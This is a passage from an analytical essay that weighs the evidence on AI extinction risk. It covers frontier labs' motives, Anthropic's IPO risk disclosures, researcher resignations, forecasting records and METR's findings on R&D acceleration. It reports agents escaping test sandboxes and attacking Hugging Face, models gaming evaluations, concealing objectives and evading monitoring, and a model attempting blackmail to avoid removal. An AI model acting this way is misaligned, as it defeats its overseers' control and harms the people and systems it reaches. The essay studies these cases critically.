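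The United States has now begun its own study. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the task force has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks leads that council, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, and the study will draw on experts including Nobel laureates. Since Sacks has blamed fear of AI on a plot by the movement's billionaires, a reassuring conclusion from his council would be weak evidence to outsiders. If the council warned of a serious risk of losing control, that would be better evidence than anything governments signed in 2023.

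## What the warnings of frontier labs are worth as evidence

The people who know most about the most capable AI systems work at the companies that build them. Their warnings are also the least independent evidence of danger, because people who already feared advanced AI founded the leading labs and many of the staff own shares in them.

### Founders who were already worried

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, early investors in DeepMind, both gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped found OpenAI that December. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant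 to ensure that AI benefited humanity, and that some employees who thought it was doing too little about safety left to form Anthropic in 2021.

Effective altruists were closely involved with OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to the company's announcement. Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses put in about $500 million the following year. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025.

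So when the head of one of these labs warns about extinction, the movement has not won over an outsider. Someone who has already taken the early worriers' opinions into account should give little extra weight to the founders' opinions. The labs' employees are a more mixed group, since a lab with thousands of staff has to hire many people who joined for the engineering work.

### The charge that fear sells

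Critics suspect that the labs' warnings are advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that the product is very powerful. Axios reports that many people saw Evan Hubinger's post about a 10% chance of extinction as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that talk of extinction had for years been an easy way for Anthropic to stand out from its competitors. Critics also accuse the companies of wanting rules that would burden their rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks said Anthropic was spreading fear to obtain such rules at the expense of start-ups.

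The share offering partly tests the charge that these warnings are marketing. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, so it was already preparing to sell shares when its staff signed the July letter and when Hubinger posted in September. It therefore had a motive to please investors throughout, but that motive would explain warnings about extinction only if investors welcomed them. The prospectus shows what Anthropic chose to tell investors.

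In the final document, released on October 26, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company held this concern. The company also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The section on risks is about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to a chart accompanying Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

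That length proves little, because investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk but can rarely sue one that lists too many, so lawyers put in everything. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The tone is more informative. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misaligned models mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and tried to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz thinks the danger is grave, so he may be quick to see understatement. If he is right about the tone, though, Anthropic's lawyers and bankers did not think that warning of extinction would help sell shares.

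The warnings did not put buyers off either. The shares began trading on November 19 and opened 34% above the offer price, valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. Investors may have ignored the warnings, or taken them as a sign of how capable the models are. Either way, the warnings did not hurt the company much. They may also have helped it in ways that would not appear in a prospectus, for instance by attracting researchers who fear AI and want an employer that shares their fear.

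Anthropic's political spending fits better with the charge that labs issue warnings to get strict rules that hurt start-ups. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. But the rules Anthropic has backed are poorly suited to that purpose. California's 2025 law on frontier models, which it endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including Anthropic. Anthropic could still gain an edge over large rivals if it already does most of what the law requires. The charge fits OpenAI much less well. The Philadelphia Inquirer named OpenAI among the backers of political committees that attack the AI safety community, and a company that issued warnings to get strict rules would be unlikely to spend money to defeat the people asking for them.

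Anthropic has given up business for a principle at least once. Nolan reports that it refused terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic's refusal makes it harder to believe that everything the company says is salesmanship, but the dispute was not about extinction.

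### Coxon, Hubinger and the staff who spoke up

A warning is more credible when the person giving it gives something up to do so, which is why Jacob Coxon's resignation had such force. Coxon, who was 27, researched pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of data. On September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure they were under, rather than fake. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

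Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which gives him even less reason to advertise Anthropic. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared what competitive pressure would lead to later. He revealed no hidden accident or broken rule, so calling him a whistleblower makes his testimony sound more like inside information than it was.

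Coxon's central factual claim was that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he added that executives and researchers tone this down in public and speak more frankly in private. Several of his colleagues, who were in a position to know, confirmed his claim. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, the 10% figure was Hubinger's personal estimate, and he rated the risk from current models as low.

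After this it is hard to argue that the fear is a pose. But one resignation is little evidence that the fear is justified, because a large workforce will nearly always produce a dramatic resignation, whether or not the danger is real. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in public alarm during a year even without any danger, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.5%.

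The size of Coxon's audience adds nothing to the value of his warning as evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post about resigning from Anthropic drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger over data centers and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Such a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one.

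Mowshowitz has a different reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, released interviews in which current and former lab employees, most of whom had already left, gave their personal views on existential risk. Mowshowitz says in his newsletter, thezvi, that the labs discourage current staff from talking about the subject, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread fear would not discourage its most worried employees from speaking, and they would not have to resign to do so. He also reprints a post by Robert O'Callahan, who quit a Google team that was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

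This is a good argument against the idea that the companies prompted their employees to give these warnings, but a weaker one against a subtler form of marketing. An executive may want to say in measured words that the technology is powerful and needs care, without wanting a team leader to announce that there is no plan. Companies generally try to control the message when they advertise. The argument also depends on Mowshowitz's account of how the labs treat their staff, and Hubinger posted his view while working at the lab that Mowshowitz thinks is strictest.

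OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn is ambiguous evidence for the same argument. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the company suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. In an open letter quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, they wrote that such dismissals were chilling the company's open culture. Outsiders can't tell who is right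 about the leak. But if other employees have become more cautious, the public now hears less of what they think, and the missing opinions could be reassuring as well as alarming.

### Pauses, and the race that went on

The companies have also taken steps that seem to go against their own interests. The step that required the least sacrifice was the July letter on slowing AI development, "Pacing the Frontier". Its more than 1,100 signers worried that without collaboration, rival companies and countries would race into dangerous territory. They asked for a slowdown that would also bind their competitors, so they gave up little by signing. They were also a minority, since Anthropic alone employed nearly five times as many people. And a person could sign out of worry about cyberattacks without believing that AI might cause extinction.

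On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to a column in the Cyprus Mail, he committed Anthropic to letting independent examiners work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Letting in examiners was the only commitment Anthropic made regardless of what others did. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where slower development depends on the whole industry taking part.

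In September, OpenAI suspended training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed both on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their isolated test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

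Anthropic's interruption was narrower. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes how the company froze and rebuilt parts of the system that produces practice environments for reinforcement learning. It had been creating new environments faster than it could check them.

Both companies had reasons to pause that were unrelated to extinction. OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any software company in that position would want to fix the flaws before someone sued. The pauses are good evidence that the labs have trouble containing their systems. They are much weaker evidence that anyone in charge expects a catastrophe, because each company resumed after repairing a specific fault, without having solved the problem that Hubinger described.

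Meanwhile, the labs kept competing. Anthropic has committed more than $800 billion to computing power, with some commitments lasting until 2045, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this. Coxon resigned over this same development. Anthropic also kept its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from security organizations outside the United States, including Britain's testing institute, as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports.

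Founders who keep building AI could still sincerely believe their own warnings. A founder might think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and that the chance would rise to 11% if her company withdrew and a less careful rival took the lead. She would keep building. A founder who privately puts the chance at 0.1% and wants to be rich would also keep building, so an outsider learns almost nothing about a founder's sincerity from seeing her build.

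The belief that everyone else would be more reckless is also very convenient. Amodei and his six co-founders had stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Coxon, who had no vested Anthropic shares to protect, told Mills that the company sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped it justify pressing ahead.

### What a lab employee can see

Lab staff have evidence that nobody else has. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that they use unreleased models for weeks before the public does and see early training data for future models months in advance. They are therefore well placed to report how fast systems are improving and how those systems behave in tests. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment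 might decline as a result. Mother Jones reports that an OpenAI executive who prepares for recursive self-improvement called the company's latest model "an important decrease in monitorability". Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to say so, and both statements concern things their engineers can observe.

Sara Hooker asked where Hubinger's 10% came from, and there is no good answer. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, explains that this matters because most people who hear a percentage from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert's estimate and not a personal guess.

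Breaking the number into parts shows how little of it private evidence can supply. Suppose someone at a lab thinks there is a 70% chance of superhuman AI within ten years, a 40% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 36% chance that this would kill everyone. Then

$$
0.70 \times 0.40 \times 0.36 \approx 0.10.
$$

She can learn a good deal about the first number from her work, something about the second, and almost nothing about the third, which depends on what goals a machine out of human control would have and how well people could resist it. A colleague who had seen all the same models but put the third number at 3.6% would arrive at 1% overall. Their overall estimates would differ by a factor of ten even though they agreed about everything they had observed.

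The estimates refer to different outcomes. Nolan gives Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity as between 10% and 25%. But Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence deserves more attention than his percentage. He leads the team whose job is to produce such a plan, so he would know, and he said it even though his employer was preparing to sell shares. The admission is also evidence about how tractable the problem is, but like other experts' concern, it can't settle how AI should rank among causes.

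The best answer to the charge that the labs' warnings are marketing is Scott Alexander's point that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Hubinger, too, was giving his in 2022, before he had anything to sell. But this means their opinion can't have come mainly from what they have since seen inside the labs. Private evidence may have strengthened Hubinger's view, but his alarm is weaker evidence about the models of 2026 because he was already alarmed before they existed.

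The most useful evidence would come from employees who joined without fearing AI and became afraid because of what they saw. Coxon and O'Callahan may be among them, but their public statements don't establish what either man believed when he was hired. Nobody has published how many of the July signers had ties to the movement, or how many had changed their minds. Without those figures, an outsider can reasonably conclude that the 1,100 signatures add somewhat to the evidence of the founders' own warnings, but far less than 1,100 independent judgments would.

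Outside examiners could remove much of this guesswork by checking what lab staff report. Anthropic has agreed to give METR "employee-like access", and OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood. METR also has roots in the movement, but its findings about a particular system are easier to verify than a forecast. The companies still control what METR can see and publish. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share, and Anthropic told its staff to withhold information about model architectures. The three OpenAI researchers had feared that these architectures would make AI systems harder to understand.

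## Whether the early arguments and forecasts came true

Anyone can check a dated forecast against events, regardless of who made or funded it. The people who worried about AI early made many such forecasts about its capabilities and fewer about its dangers. But their books and essays describe how a dangerous machine would behave, and researchers can now compare those descriptions with real systems.

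### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by 2036. Half of that time has passed and it has not arrived, so the forecast is still open. The forecast would be hard to prove wrong in any case. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, that will favor a 10% forecast over a 1% forecast by a likelihood ratio of 10, but if it doesn't, that will favor the 1% forecast by a ratio of only 1.1. A 10% chance was enough to justify a grant program, but it was not a bold prediction.

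It wasn't unusual either. The combined forecast of AI researchers surveyed that year was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years.

The movement's most detailed forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, in 2020. She used the computing power of the human brain as a guide to how much computation training a transformative model would take, then estimated when falling prices and growing budgets would make that affordable. Her median date was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040 and raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. By November 2026 she was working at METR, and Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. A forecaster who weighs the evidence well should be surprised about equally often in both directions.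 Cotra's large revisions have all been toward earlier dates, which suggests that her 2020 report was too cautious. She was right that powerful AI could come within decades, but her model underestimated how fast it would improve.

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to score. Matthews says the predictions that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 were very accurate, and that their main error was greatly underestimating how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. By April 2026, Matthews thought it was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion, at least 25% more. Matthews chose these people because they had done well, so their success is weak evidence of how accurate the movement's other forecasters were. Wildeford's record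 has some outside support, since Mowshowitz's *AI #154* notes that Wildeford won the forecasting competition run by Scott Alexander's blog.

A tournament is a fairer test because it also records the forecasts of people who did badly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the near-term predictions from its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four questions about AI, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

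The experts were also the more worried group, so these results favor the worried group on AI's capabilities, but they don't show whether it was right about the danger. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on near-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

The worriers have also made some badly wrong forecasts. In his Guardian review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds, fairly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Cotra underestimated a trend that was already under way, but Yudkowsky put a date on a catastrophe from a technology that barely existed, and forecasts of human extinction from AI are more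 like his.

Several dated forecasts can soon be checked. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely year for superhuman AI, although its authors' median dates were later. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November 2026 Kokotajlo's group again predicted an AI able to match a lab's researchers sometime in 2027. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research responded by giving a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. A year without such an outcome would be only weak evidence against his estimate. Someone who began with equal credence in Shlegeris's 20% and a rival estimate of 1% would still give Shlegeris's about 45% credence afterwards.

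The broad claim about AI capabilities has held up well. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. According to Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT could complete programming tasks of about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks of about 12 hours, an increase of more than 1,400-fold. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is too poorly designed to justify how heavily people rely on it, and it covers mainly software work. Even if the true increase were ten times smaller, it would still far exceed what most forecasters expected.

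### The machine Bostrom imagined and the ones people built

The danger claim rests on an older argument, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from Bostrom, Russell and others.

1. People can't state everything they want, so any goal they give a machine will leave something out. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to keep running, gather resources, improve itself and stop people from changing the goal.
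3. A machine that can improve its own intelligence may do so again and again, and soon far surpass people.
4. When people notice that the machine isn't doing what they meant, and try to correct it or switch it off, it will resist.
5. By then it will be able to anticipate and defeat whatever they try.

The machine in *Superintelligence* usually pursues a goal that its makers have written down. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. Instead of writing such a goal into a language model, developers train it to predict vast amounts of human writing, then adjust its behavior by rewarding answers and actions that people or automated tests rate highly. As a result, the model can explain why nobody wanted paralyzed faces long before it is capable of paralyzing them.

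This difference is reassuring, but less so than it looks. Bostrom pointed out that his machine might understand its makers perfectly well and still follow the written goal. Similarly, a language model's training can reward something other than what its developers want. If training rewards a model for writing programs that pass automated tests, the model may learn to fool the tests, even if it fully understands that the developers want working programs.

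Language models were also close at first to what Karnofsky had called a "tool". ChatGPT answered questions, and the user decided what to do with the answers. Karnofsky was therefore right in 2012 that very capable software need not act on its own. But in 2025 companies began to sell agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that carry out long tasks themselves. His critics were right not to rely on the safer design, because it offers no protection if companies can make more money from a riskier one.

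### Ben Garfinkel's criticisms

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in the movement who later directed GovAI, questioned the classic argument well before ChatGPT. He set out his doubts most fully in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours.

He objected that the early texts mostly imagined a single system going abruptly from harmless to overwhelming. If AI improves gradually, people will meet the same problems in weaker systems first and will have chances to fix them or to stop. He also doubted that the range of possible machines shows which ones people are likely to build. Most conceivable goals would be disastrous if a superintelligence pursued them, but engineers don't choose goals at random. Similarly, most houses stand, even though most ways of piling up bricks wouldn't produce a stable house, because builders aim for stability and correct their mistakes.

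His subtlest criticism was of the idea that a machine first becomes brilliant and then turns out to have the wrong goal. In practice, the same training shapes both what a system can do and what it tends to do. A cleaning robot that smashes vases is a bad cleaning robot, so its makers will keep working on it before they sell it. Making AI more useful may therefore require making it behave better.

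Garfinkel also complained that very few people had examined these arguments carefully, although many had chosen careers because of them. His complaint suggests that in 2020 effective altruists were confident in the classic argument partly because others in the movement accepted it. He still supported work on the problem and thought there were other reasons to worry about AI.

### Comparing the argument with behavior

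| Early argument | Status in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI will pursue goals that differ from its designers' | Observed | Agents have pursued high test scores at the expense of what developers wanted |
| AI will deceive people | Partly observed | Models have concealed what they were doing, but nobody has found a long-term hidden plan |
| AI will resist correction | Partly observed | A model attempted blackmail in tests, but developers can still stop and retrain their models |
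| AI will leap suddenly from weak to overwhelming | Contradicted so far | Models from several companies have improved over years |
| AI will escape human control permanently | Not observed | No existing system has come close |

The evidence is clearest on goals. Mother Jones reports that frontier models tend to put scoring well on evaluations ahead of their designers' wishes. This resembles the reward tampering that Karnofsky described in 2016, except that he feared a system might behave well until it had passed every test. Real models have often cheated during the tests, when developers could catch them. That is far less dangerous, and it is also what one would expect from Garfinkel's gradual picture.

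Some of this behavior, such as attempted blackmail, is hard to classify. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* cites a BBC report from May 2025 that Anthropic's tests had found its model "sometimes willing" to attempt to blackmail engineers who said they would remove it. The early texts described this resistance. But Anthropic had set up the situation to see what the model would do, and the human writing used to train such models includes many stories in which a threatened character resorts to blackmail. The test shows that such behavior can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary use or whether anything like a stable aim lies behind it.

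OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against the bleakest version of the argument, in which people have only one chance to get a powerful system right. The company withdrew the planned model because of alignment failures, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188*, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 18. Developers noticed the problem in time to act on it, but they may miss the next one because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

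### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 26 METR published a short independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Mother Jones cites the attack as a prominent case of models putting test scores ahead of their designers' wishes.

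On September 16, the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed their book and the year's events. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe the attack as part of a longer series. They write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and became widely active online in June. Citing the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they describe successive "civilizations" of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks, sought resources and internet access, and investigated their own mortality.

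On this reading, the attack confirms much of the early argument. The agents pursued a goal their developers did not want. To reach it, they sought resources and access without being told to, and they worked together to get them.

A skeptic can accept all these facts and still conclude less from them. OpenAI had trained these agents to get high scores, given them a hacking task, and contained them badly. The agents then tried to improve their score by hacking. Their talk of leaders and mortality may reflect the human writing they learned from more than any wish to survive, and readers can easily read too much into words like "civilization". The agents also failed to stay hidden, and people stopped them.

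The attack is strong evidence about agents' goals because it would have been unlikely if training reliably gave them the aims that developers intend. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because agents that chase scores might attack a company whether or not a more capable system would eventually cause a failure that people could not contain. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about superhuman machines, which nobody has built, so no event of the past year could directly confirm or refute the claim in its title.

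### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement could still produce a sudden leap, as I. J. Good expected. In November 2026, two reports gave conflicting evidence about whether that process had begun.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, draws on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with its staff. METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measure, an index combining many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

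METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old rate, which adds 0.9 years' worth of old progress each year. By METR's guess, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of those 0.9 years.

OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on November 18. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's own capability index had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. The comparison probably understates any acceleration, because Epoch's average already includes most of the months that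 OpenAI's figure covers.

OpenAI's staff found the agents useful. The share of research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's staff for three months to keep their agents. But researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind the latest models, and the agents' success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run models.

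Agents can be useful even when overall gains are slow. Suppose a research team spends 40% of its time coding and the rest waiting for experiments or deciding what to try. If agents make only the coding faster, by ten times, the whole project takes 64% as long, so the team works about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

METR's finding depends on debatable choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary account, reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026) reports that the benchmarks favor tasks with easily checked answers and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls,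 Anthropic's staff guessed that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drove the acceleration could help rivals go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. METR did depart from the company's public account, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

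Even a confirmed doubling in the pace of progress would not by itself show that an intelligence explosion had begun. Progress that used to take a year would take six months. If the pace then stayed the same, ten years' worth would take five years. If each year's worth instead raised the pace by half, the next would take four months, the one after that less than three, and all ten about 18 months. Only the second case is an explosion, and an observer who had seen only the initial doubling couldn't tell which was happening.

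AI progress has changed pace before for an ordinary reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models made one jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI's help played a large part in the change of pace in late 2025. It saw no major bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident in this because its view had changed several times during the project.

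METR's finding surprised some people close to AI safety. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI's data suggest that it gained far less speed with similar tools, which makes that extrapolation look much less safe.

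### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued publicly that autumn about what all this means. Pinker had expressed skepticism about AI doom in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Alexander challenged him to a debate. They instead exchanged long letters, which cover most of what informed people still disagree about.

Pinker argues that people who worry about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. In his 2018 book, he added that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, a point LeCun later made too. He also argued that the classic scenario contradicts itself, because it requires people clever enough to build a superintelligence but foolish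 enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can outwit everyone but cannot understand what they meant.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word "intelligent" raises philosophical difficulties. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, which suggests that their abilities tend to rise together. He also recalled a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and others, which "proved" that machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person. Garfinkel, who mocked this common reason for dismissing the danger of AI, later criticized the standard arguments that the danger is real.

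Alexander then compared Pinker's past doubts with what happened. By his account, Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 soon did such sums easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander had predicted in 2022 that larger models would fix such failures. He has by far the better record on what AI would be able to do.

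Pinker (2026) focused his answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on extinction and distinguished AI safety from AI doom. He quoted the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence covers the land with factories, releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts the survivors with drones. He also cited Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. Pinker's doubts about language models proved wrong, but that doesn't show that he is wrong about extinction, because a model's ability to solve harder problems is not evidence for any particular story about how everyone dies.

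Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, develops this objection in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). Kaveh accepts that people may build a misaligned superintelligence, but complains that worriers spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then a few vague paragraphs on how it would kill us. The better chess player wins even if nobody can say how, but in the physical world it takes a long time to haul enough material to build a machine civilization, and someone might notice the preparations for a worldwide attack. This is a good reason to doubt the dates in *AI 2027*. It is less persuasive over a longer period, in which people might build the factories themselves and hand over control of them.

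The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with Pinker's point about motives, since the agents needed no desire to dominate anyone, but it shows that a machine can cause serious trouble without one. It also weakens his claim that a very clever machine would not make elementary mistakes about what people want, because the agents probably did not misunderstand anything. Training had rewarded them for scores, and they pursued scores. The evidence for Pinker's faith in testing is mixed, because OpenAI discovered the problem through a test, but the test itself got out of control.

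### Right about the topic or right for the stated reasons?

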